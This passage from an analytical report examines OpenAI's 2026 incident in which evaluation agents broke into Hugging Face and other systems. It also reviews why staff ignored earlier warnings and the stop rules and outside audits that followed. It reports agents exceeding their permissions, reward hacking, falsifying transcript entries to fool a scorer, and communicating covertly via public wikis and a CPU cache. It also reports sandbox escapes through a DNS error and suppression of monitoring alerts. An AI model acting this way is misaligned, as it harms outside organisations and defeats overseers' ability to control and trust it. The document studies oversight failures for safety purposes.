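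Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, which did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers, contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to find out whether OpenAI's data had been reached.

On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same intruder, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

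OpenAI discovered what the agents had done because they had also attacked its own systems. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, although Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's server.

### Which step failed

The table applies the four steps from warning sign to stop to each occasion on which OpenAI's staff saw a problem.

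| Date | Noticed | Reported to people who could decide | Judged serious | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Yes, by an internal team | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | Yes, after an alert | Yes, at least to on-call staff who could advise a stop | Not seriously enough to stop the run | No |
| 5 July | Yes, after the server failed | Partly, because leaders did not grasp what the messages meant | Yes, as a security flaw | Yes, until 7 July |
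| 19–20 July | Yes, after an alert | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the first two occasions, somebody noticed the misbehaviour weeks before the breach, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The response of 5 July is harder to classify because all four steps took place, but only for the part of the problem that looked like an ordinary security flaw. Similarly, NASA resumed flights in 2002 after welding the cracks in its fuel lines but before it properly understood their cause.

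### Familiar cheating

Staff may have carried on because they were used to models that cheated. Reward hacking is when a model scores well by exploiting how its developers grade a task instead of doing what they wanted. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this "a common problem in training and evaluations" and says that all of today's leading language models do it. Most cases are simple, such as looking up the answer on a public website, and a clever shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants. An agent that had got onto the internet to find a missing file could look like just another case to somebody who had seen many of them.

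The 27 June alert also had a reassuring explanation, because it came from ExploitGym, a test in which staff would expect to see hacking. But the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not their assigned target. After the Lion Air crash, a partial explanation had made it easier for the FAA to keep the 737 MAX flying, and tracing the alert to ExploitGym may have had a similar effect.

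This could be normalization of deviance, but the evidence is much weaker than it was for the O-rings. Vaughan could trace how each acceptance of damage carried into the next review because NASA had kept the documents. Nobody has shown that the on-call staff in June knew about the May sighting or treated it as a precedent. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. It is unclear whether the researchers knew this in May or learned it after the breach.

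### Knowledge that did not reach the leaders

The evidence of structural secrecy is better. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it in June, but the leaders of the July response did not understand its significance. This helps explain why OpenAI restarted the evaluations so soon. Leaders who thought they had a faulty server would naturally repair it. If they had known that agents had been sharing discoveries for weeks, they would have had more reason to ask what else the agents had found.

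However, structural secrecy does not explain why the on-call staff advised against a stop on 27 June. The responders had found the message board, so the on-call staff probably knew about it by then. The claim that leaders did not understand also comes from OpenAI alone, and it is convenient for the leaders.

### A problem without an owner

OpenAI calls the breach the first known case in which a group of AI agents carried out an unauthorised attack together. It also says that agents can misbehave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", and that several specialist teams may be needed to respond. The company is now specifying which teams must respond and who can decide to stop the work, which suggests that responsibility had been unclear. A security engineer could have seen the agents' behaviour as cheating for researchers to deal with,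 while a researcher could have seen it as a network problem for security.

Novelty alone is a weak explanation, because NASA and the FAA had been more willing to stop flights for new cracks in the fuel lines and unexplained battery failures in the 787 than for problems they thought they understood. But cracked metal and battery fires were clearly the responsibility of the people who stopped the flights. OpenAI's staff may have faced a new problem that wasn't clearly anyone's responsibility.

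Staff did not need a new category to recognise some of this behaviour, though. OpenAI had already decided which agents could use the internet, and in May the team saw one break that rule. The familiar parts of the behaviour may have hidden the new part. Staff had seen models cheat, and security teams had seen network scans, but agents with separate tasks had not previously worked together like this.

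Neither investigation examined deadlines or commercial incentives, so outsiders cannot tell whether production pressure also influenced the staff.

### Training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI's problem differed from NASA's because training can make a model more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a reward, whereas NASA's decision to accept a damaged O-ring did not make the next ring more likely to erode.

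OpenAI gives an example in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the test, copied the original and received a reward. In another case, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no legitimate way to do so. It gave itself extra powers over the computer, changed the time and again received a reward.

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that this sort of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, had risen sharply.

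An invented example shows how quickly such a habit could grow. Suppose a model tries a forbidden route on one task in 1,000, and each round of training raises that rate by half. After ten rounds the rate is

0.001 × 1.5^10 ≈ 0.058,

or about one task in 17. In practice developers also find and block many of these routes, which works in the opposite direction. OpenAI says it has blocked the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed.

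The May sighting may therefore have been a better chance to intervene than the June alert. If OpenAI had paused training in May and investigated, it might have prevented the model from learning some of these habits. By 27 June much of that training had presumably happened, and stopping a single evaluation would not have changed the model. But stopping it would have given responders a reason to inspect the server, where they could have found the compromise eight days earlier.

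### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it resumed ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some coordinated the others. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. The newer agent then gave out hundreds of assignments.

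Most of this work served no purpose even for the agents. Within hours they had discovered how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scoring program, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions online.

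The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked entry, although the faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

Anyone who had read the agents' reasoning would have recognised much of this behaviour as wrong. In one excerpt in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." But OpenAI was not monitoring these runs closely enough to catch such behaviour. OpenAI said its earlier monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on coding agents its staff used than on research runs.

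### What the outside investigators could not examine

The investigation was partly independent. OpenAI did not pay for it, though it supplied free computing credits. It also shared about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent only six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

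The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk's team caught the model making mistakes, and warned that it might have described the other agents too charitably. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

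They reported little about the staff decisions before the breach. The agreed period began on 26 June, but they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server. They examined the models' behaviour, and OpenAI's investigation process was out of scope. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, mostly to understand the agents and the data. OpenAI is therefore still almost the only source on what its staff knew and decided in May and June.

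### How much hindsight explains

In its technical report OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight is a reasonable defence against the charge that staff should have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because it is easy to pick out the few alerts that mattered after a breach. Staff had seen agents break the rules of a test in late May and June, but OpenAI has not reported that anybody knew the agents had used other people's logins.

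OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run without predicting the breach, just by enforcing the isolation that the company had intended from the beginning. By OpenAI's own account, its responders had already connected the alert with ExploitGym and the message board on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the system covers research runs that the company previously watched less closely. But it is weaker evidence that the system would catch the next incident, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this one, and they may miss a different kind of attack.

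A day's warning would also have come almost two weeks after the June alert. Earlier detection would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June nobody did. OpenAI has since begun to tighten its rules on when staff must pause work, which addresses the failure to act more directly than earlier detection would.

### What the critics said

Reporters judged OpenAI more harshly than it had judged itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". This is fair, but it combines two failures. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for about a week, but its staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May and June.

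The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did. The company said the signals could have led to an earlier response, which might or might not have prevented the breach. The agents used new flaws after the July repair, so an earlier repair of the same kind could have failed too. The article is more persuasive about training. It says the most uncomfortable finding in the report is that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

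Another criticism, made by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was that the technical report omitted both the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and the messages they had sent. That same day, OpenAI quoted several of the messages in its accompanying post, and Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended weakness, so the agents had broken an explicit rule.

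Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would help outsiders understand the attack, but they would not show why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue, which internal messages and incident logs might. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states have told it to preserve its documents.

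OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded before the breach. It has admitted that it could have responded earlier, but it has not published the reasons for the June advice, so it is not yet clear which part of its decision-making failed.

### A second message board

On 4 September outside researchers published evidence of a similar case. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents working on a web research test left one another answers on public wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit. On 24 May they started posting on a disused German site for software developers. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing what looked like spam. In the week from 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits. The agents detected that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup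 copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

The moderator had seen the anomaly as it happened, but had no obvious reason to connect it with a test at OpenAI. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. Willison presumes OpenAI shut the agents down. If he is right, someone at OpenAI may have stopped one group of agents for unauthorised communication five days before the on-call staff let another group continue. But the test might simply have ended.

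Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about the episode for weeks. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, which Willison quotes, that officials had learned of it weeks earlier and that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident.

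If OpenAI learned about the wikis only after the Hugging Face breach, its silence affected what the public knew but could not have influenced the June decision. If some staff already knew in June, they had evidence that the message board on the software server was part of a wider pattern. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has not said publicly whether its July investigators used the earlier case.

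## What AI developers did after their agents' failures, and whether they are learning

When OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped much of the work, which its staff had not done in May or June. Over the next four months, the company halted training twice, held back a new model and rewrote many of its rules. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, halted evaluations.

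These steps could mean that AI developers are learning from their failures, or they could be what any organization does after a scandal, before old habits return. NASA reformed itself after losing Columbia, yet two years later a senior manager told a design review that parts could fly without certification, and nobody objected.

### Stops and restarts

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the first round of pauses. Immediately after the breach, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused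 AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

Other developers had similar problems. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names Google among the companies affected.

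| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Connects its agents with the Hugging Face breach, announces it, and pauses research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet |
| July to August | Anthropic | Finds that its models also breached real systems, and halts evaluations |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reports a two-week pause in training models for release; its largest planned run stays on hold, as do many jobs involving Astra, an upcoming model |
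| September | OpenAI | Reports access to Australia's Medicare that it had learned of in August |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses frontier training after a model gets out of its closed environment |
| September | OpenAI | Shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes frontier training after 11 days |
| Early October | Anthropic | Begins limiting its newest models' access to the live internet |
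| 23 October | OpenAI | Announces the restart, and says that frontier training will have no live internet access |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Signs agreements with four outside assessors; California sues the company |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Publishes its rules for research, internal use and release, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Calls for shared limits on how capable AI systems become |

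The September pause is the best evidence of whether OpenAI had changed, because OpenAI reports no pause after a similar fault in May, when an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how a model in training did so again on 20 September, this time to use another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all training of its most capable models.

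The Hugging Face breach had happened in between, so everyone at OpenAI knew where such behaviour could lead. NASA likewise grounded its shuttles in 2005 after a piece of foam broke off and missed the orbiter, because people remembered Columbia. It is harder to know how OpenAI will respond to a small violation once the memory of the breach has faded.

The September incident also showed that the first repair was not enough. By then OpenAI had replaced live internet access with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of parts of the web where models can practise searching and browsing. The model got out through an error in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company then used its strongest models to attack its own defences. According to Business Standard, OpenAI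 had kept some connections for tasks such as logging and authentication, and the attacking agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

The agents could also communicate without any network. ETV Bharat reports that they changed data in a processor's cache, a small store of recently used information, and measured how long it took to load. OpenAI says that it fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. Its tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This is useful evidence about OpenAI's current models, but a more capable successor might manage a route that they find difficult.

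OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in 2026, which had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

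OpenAI knew more about the immediate cause of the September escape than NASA knew about its cracked fuel lines when it resumed flights in 2002. OpenAI corrected a DNS setting and strengthened containment before restarting, but its models still tended to look for ways out.

OpenAI has also been searching its records for earlier failures. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. The number suggests the problem was widespread, but the list would be shorter if OpenAI had not looked. Its report about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, came the month after it learned of the access, so the public did not always hear about an incident as soon as OpenAI found it.

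### The rules for stopping

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already had a section on detecting, investigating and responding to critical safety incidents before the breach, but it did not lead the on-call staff to stop the evaluation in June. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. It was franker in the accompanying post, where it wrote that they "should have triggered an earlier response".

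The most important new rule gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish conclusively that a severe alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity that triggered it. The alerts come from an automated system that watches the models' internal activity, actions and written reasoning, and pages the teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary.

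The new rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so uncertainty should lead to a stop. In June the on-call staff could let the run go on without proving that the agents' behaviour was harmless. At Thiokol in 1986, the burden was on those who wanted to stop, and Lund changed his recommendation because he could not prove that the O-rings would fail.

The rule should also save time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI's central system, Control Room, can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. With the 30-minute limit, the time from alert to stop should be just over half an hour. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, and agents read 956 stored secrets in that time. At a steady rate, they would have read nearly 90 in half an hour, so the new limit would have reduced the number by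 about nine-tenths.

False alarms could wear the rule down. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI monitors 10,000 agent runs a day and one contains a serious violation. The monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. The share of alerts that are real is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

Responders would dismiss about ten false alarms for every real one, and might start to assume that new alerts were false too. That would be normalization of deviance in the procedure meant to prevent it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by regularly checking a sample of dismissed alerts.

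OpenAI has automated its response to one kind of violation. Work now stops if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November rules. Nobody has to judge how serious the breach is while a deadline is approaching. But the stop works only if somebody has defined the violation in advance and the monitor detects it.

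Control Room is similarly mechanical. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing output. Once Control Room has marked a job as terminated, the model can produce nothing more for it. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. A researcher therefore can't keep a job going by leaving the stop procedure out of its code.

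### Safety cases and the right to decide

Other dangerous industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. On 28 September, eight days into the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

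Six weeks later, Raj reported that every research job that runs agents must be linked to an approved safety case. That is quick progress, unless "safety case" now means something less demanding. A document can meet the requirement without containing a good argument, and approval offers little protection if approvers grant it routinely. NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings also sounded strict, but Mulloy waived it six times in a row.

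The rules on who decides have changed less. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It says the advisory group "may" review such decisions. Final authority therefore seems to remain with people who are also responsible for releasing products.

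A leader's power to overrule a safety group need not be a flaw, since somebody has to weigh the benefits against the risk. Griffin overruled two senior officials in 2006 after hearing and answering their objections. But a leader who does this should have to do it openly and give the reasons in writing.

The table separates the rules in force from those that OpenAI has promised or not yet completed.

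| Subject | In force by November 2026 | Promised or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for all training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Better ways to measure whether monitors can detect misbehaviour |
| Severe alerts | A pause unless staff can rule out a real violation within 30 minutes; an automatic stop if a model in training reaches the internet | Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems in general |
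| Decision rights | A safety review before each new stage | Clearer rules, announced in August, on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run |
| Safety cases | An approved one for every research job that runs agents | A framework setting out what they must contain |
| General policy | Separate rules for research, internal use and release | The revision of the Preparedness Framework announced in August |
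| Outside scrutiny | Studies by four assessors | The employee-level access that Altman pledged in September |

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run its models. The company would save money every day it relaxed the rule, while the harm might not appear for months. NASA's managers faced similar incentives with the shuttle's software tests, which they proposed cutting because the software had a good record.

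### What the assessors may report

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the four assessors' tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

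In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators and give them the same level of access as an employee. OpenAI instead gives assessors the access it thinks each study needs. It calls this a first phase, so the fuller access may still come.

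Apollo's terms with OpenAI show that outsiders will find it hardest to report what they learn from talking to employees. Apollo cannot publish such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

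These terms may work well for a study of models, which leave transcripts and test results, but they would work less well for finding out why people carried on after a warning. The most important unanswered question about June is what the on-call staff were thinking, and the best evidence apart from internal messages would be conversations with them. None of the four studies focuses on how OpenAI's managers respond to bad news.

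### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already normalizing deviance through four mechanisms. Two, production pressure and structural secrecy, were also central to Vaughan's account of NASA. The third is false assurance from prior success, when people treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, when regulators become too close to the companies they regulate.

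OpenAI's conduct before the breach supports much of this. The company had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents later escaped, and it did not run its reasoning monitors on the evaluations involved. Trusting a barrier because it passed earlier tests is a form of false assurance, although the agents escaped partly through previously unknown flaws. The leaders who handled the July outage also did not understand what other staff had seen in May and June, which fits structural secrecy.

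Barkett and colleagues illustrate structural secrecy with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. The operators had grown used to handling small anomalies informally because they could not treat every one as a crisis. These workarounds hid how far daily practice had moved from the written procedures. When several faults occurred together, the instruments gave confusing readings and the operators' training did not cover the combination.

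AI laboratories have a similar problem with reward hacking, which is too common to investigate every time. They need a way to handle routine cheating quickly without dismissing unusual cases, such as an agent that cheats by breaking into a server.

Barkett and colleagues think oversight has eroded furthest of all. Developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. The knowledge needed to check their work comes from building the models, so it accumulates inside the same companies. "Erosion" is an odd word for this, because AI developers never had a strong regulator. The FAA was once more independent of Boeing, whereas outside scrutiny of OpenAI increased in 2026.

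The case for production pressure is weakest when applied to OpenAI's conduct since July. The company accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that, in an essay of 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If that is true, competition was pushing OpenAI to continue and it stopped anyway. But OpenAI is the only source for these setbacks, and it has a reason to emphasise its sacrifice.

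The best candidate for normalization of deviance after July is a less obvious change at OpenAI. The company originally wanted models that would not try to leave their sandboxes. It now writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and so relies heavily on containment. The O-ring engineers made a comparable change when they stopped asking why gas was reaching a ring it should never have touched and instead calculated how much damage the ring could survive.

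The comparison with NASA is limited because NASA accepted the erosion and left the joint unchanged, while OpenAI has stated the problem openly, strengthened the barriers and begun training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI's approach would become normalization if a long period without escapes persuaded the company that its models were no longer dangerous, when only the barriers had prevented escapes.

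### Learning, or normalization?

When researchers leave and companies rewrite their safety policies, standards may be slipping, but Barkett and colleagues admit that the same evidence could show organizations adapting under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI developers know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They doubt that this awareness is enough, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

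They propose telling the two accounts apart by comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings and make the thresholds for action stricter or more precise. If they are normalizing deviance, revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and further entrench provisions for adjusting to rivals.

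Two revisions from before the breach fit normalization better. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, set out how the company would respond if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also expanded automated testing, alongside slower studies by experts. The automated tests may be good, but the stated reason for expanding them was to keep pace with more frequent improvements to the models.

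In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped a pledge to pause, which clearly made the policy more permissive. A developer can reasonably defend such a change by arguing that if it stops alone, less careful companies will take the lead. But because that argument rests on competition, the change would count as normalization under the proposed test even if the argument were correct. The test identifies what a company is responding to, but it is little help in judging whether the response is wise.

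Anthropic's conduct complicates the result, because it still halted evaluations after dropping the pledge, when it discovered its models' breaches. It later began limiting its newest models' access to the internet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* dates the restrictions to about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement of 23 October. A company can therefore still halt work after dropping its promise to do so, although outsiders then have fewer commitments to hold it to.

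OpenAI's revisions since July, by contrast, came after security failures, and most of them made the rules stricter. On the face of it, this is what we would expect if the company were learning.

Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because AI companies release models so often. Suppose rivals make important releases at random, twice a month on average. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given policy revision is

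1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86.

So about 86% of revisions would closely follow a competitive event even if rivals had no influence on the revisions. If serious safety findings came only once every four months, 22% of revisions would closely follow one by chance, and a revision soon after a finding would be more informative. But safety findings have also been frequent since July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, refers to 80 known incidents, and with that many, almost any revision will closely follow one. Researchers applying the test will have to rely mainly on what the revisions contain.

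Even a stricter policy may be a response to outside pressure. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of having ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The allegations remain unproven, but a company that expects such a suit has good reason to tighten its rules even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

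The pause in training is much weaker evidence of learning if recent publicity would have made even a company that had not learned more likely to stop. As a rough illustration, suppose that after an incident like the one on 20 September, a company that had learned would stop training with probability 0.8, and one that had normalized such incidents would stop with probability 0.1. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be 89% confident of learning after seeing the pause. If publicity would have raised the second company's probability of stopping to 0.4, that confidence should be 67%, which is still above the initial 50%.

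Better evidence of whether developers are learning will come when the publicity has died down and a rival has released a stronger model. Business Standard reports that OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until it has adequate safeguards. Unless the company says beforehand what counts as adequate, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it later restores access because the safeguards improved or because the restriction became inconvenient.

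In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI moves towards such advance commitments by proposing that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing successive thresholds of capability. It suggests that these thresholds could be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also wants shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, which suggests that it does not expect its own restraint to survive competition indefinitely.

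Barkett and colleagues would go further. They want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship, and they want companies to answer safety objections in writing. They also propose an independent investigator modelled on the NTSB and a confidential, blame-free system for reporting incidents, like aviation's. Such an investigator could ask about the June decision and publish the answer without OpenAI's permission.

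### Three predictions

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, doubted that a developer would withdraw a model even after catching it trying to escape. OpenAI did quarantine the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence against his view. But that was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, so it lost no customers by doing this. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, reproducing one exploit and copying private evaluation data into a public dataset. It was still available the following month, when the outside investigators used it to read the transcripts.

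OpenAI had an argument for treating Sol differently. In tests after the breach, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls. That is a good reason to keep a product in use, but it is also the kind of reason we would expect given Shlegeris's doubt, since a developer can nearly always find a difference between the model that misbehaved and the version it sells.

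In July, OpenAI described a long-running model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. The company treated this as a lesson for future releases. Shlegeris's prediction has not been fully tested, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scoring program, not to escape OpenAI's control, and the company has not yet had to decide whether to withdraw its most profitable model because it tried to escape.

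Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, warned in 2025 that people were drifting into using insecure agents. He has largely been right that the agents are insecure. OpenAI's agents got out of two closed environments within about ten weeks and affected organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. The evidence of drift is more mixed. Since July OpenAI has restricted its agents' internet access during training. But it is also using agents for more of its own security work and expects models to do most of that work soon, so its staff will be relying on agents to contain other agents.

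In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack might be the last warning this clear. The agents had falsified some records, but only to deceive an automated scorer. More capable agents might also try to deceive people, and be better at it. The September escape does not refute her claim, because it was easier to detect, did far less harm, and happened when OpenAI already knew what to look for.

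Later findings give her fear some support. According to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI research from November that found more capable models harder to supervise. Much of the company's monitoring depends on models writing down what they intend to do, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when it doesn't.

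OpenAI has so far detected enough of this behaviour to report it, which is encouraging. But these reports cannot settle Cotra's point, because the incidents that would best support it are those nobody has found.
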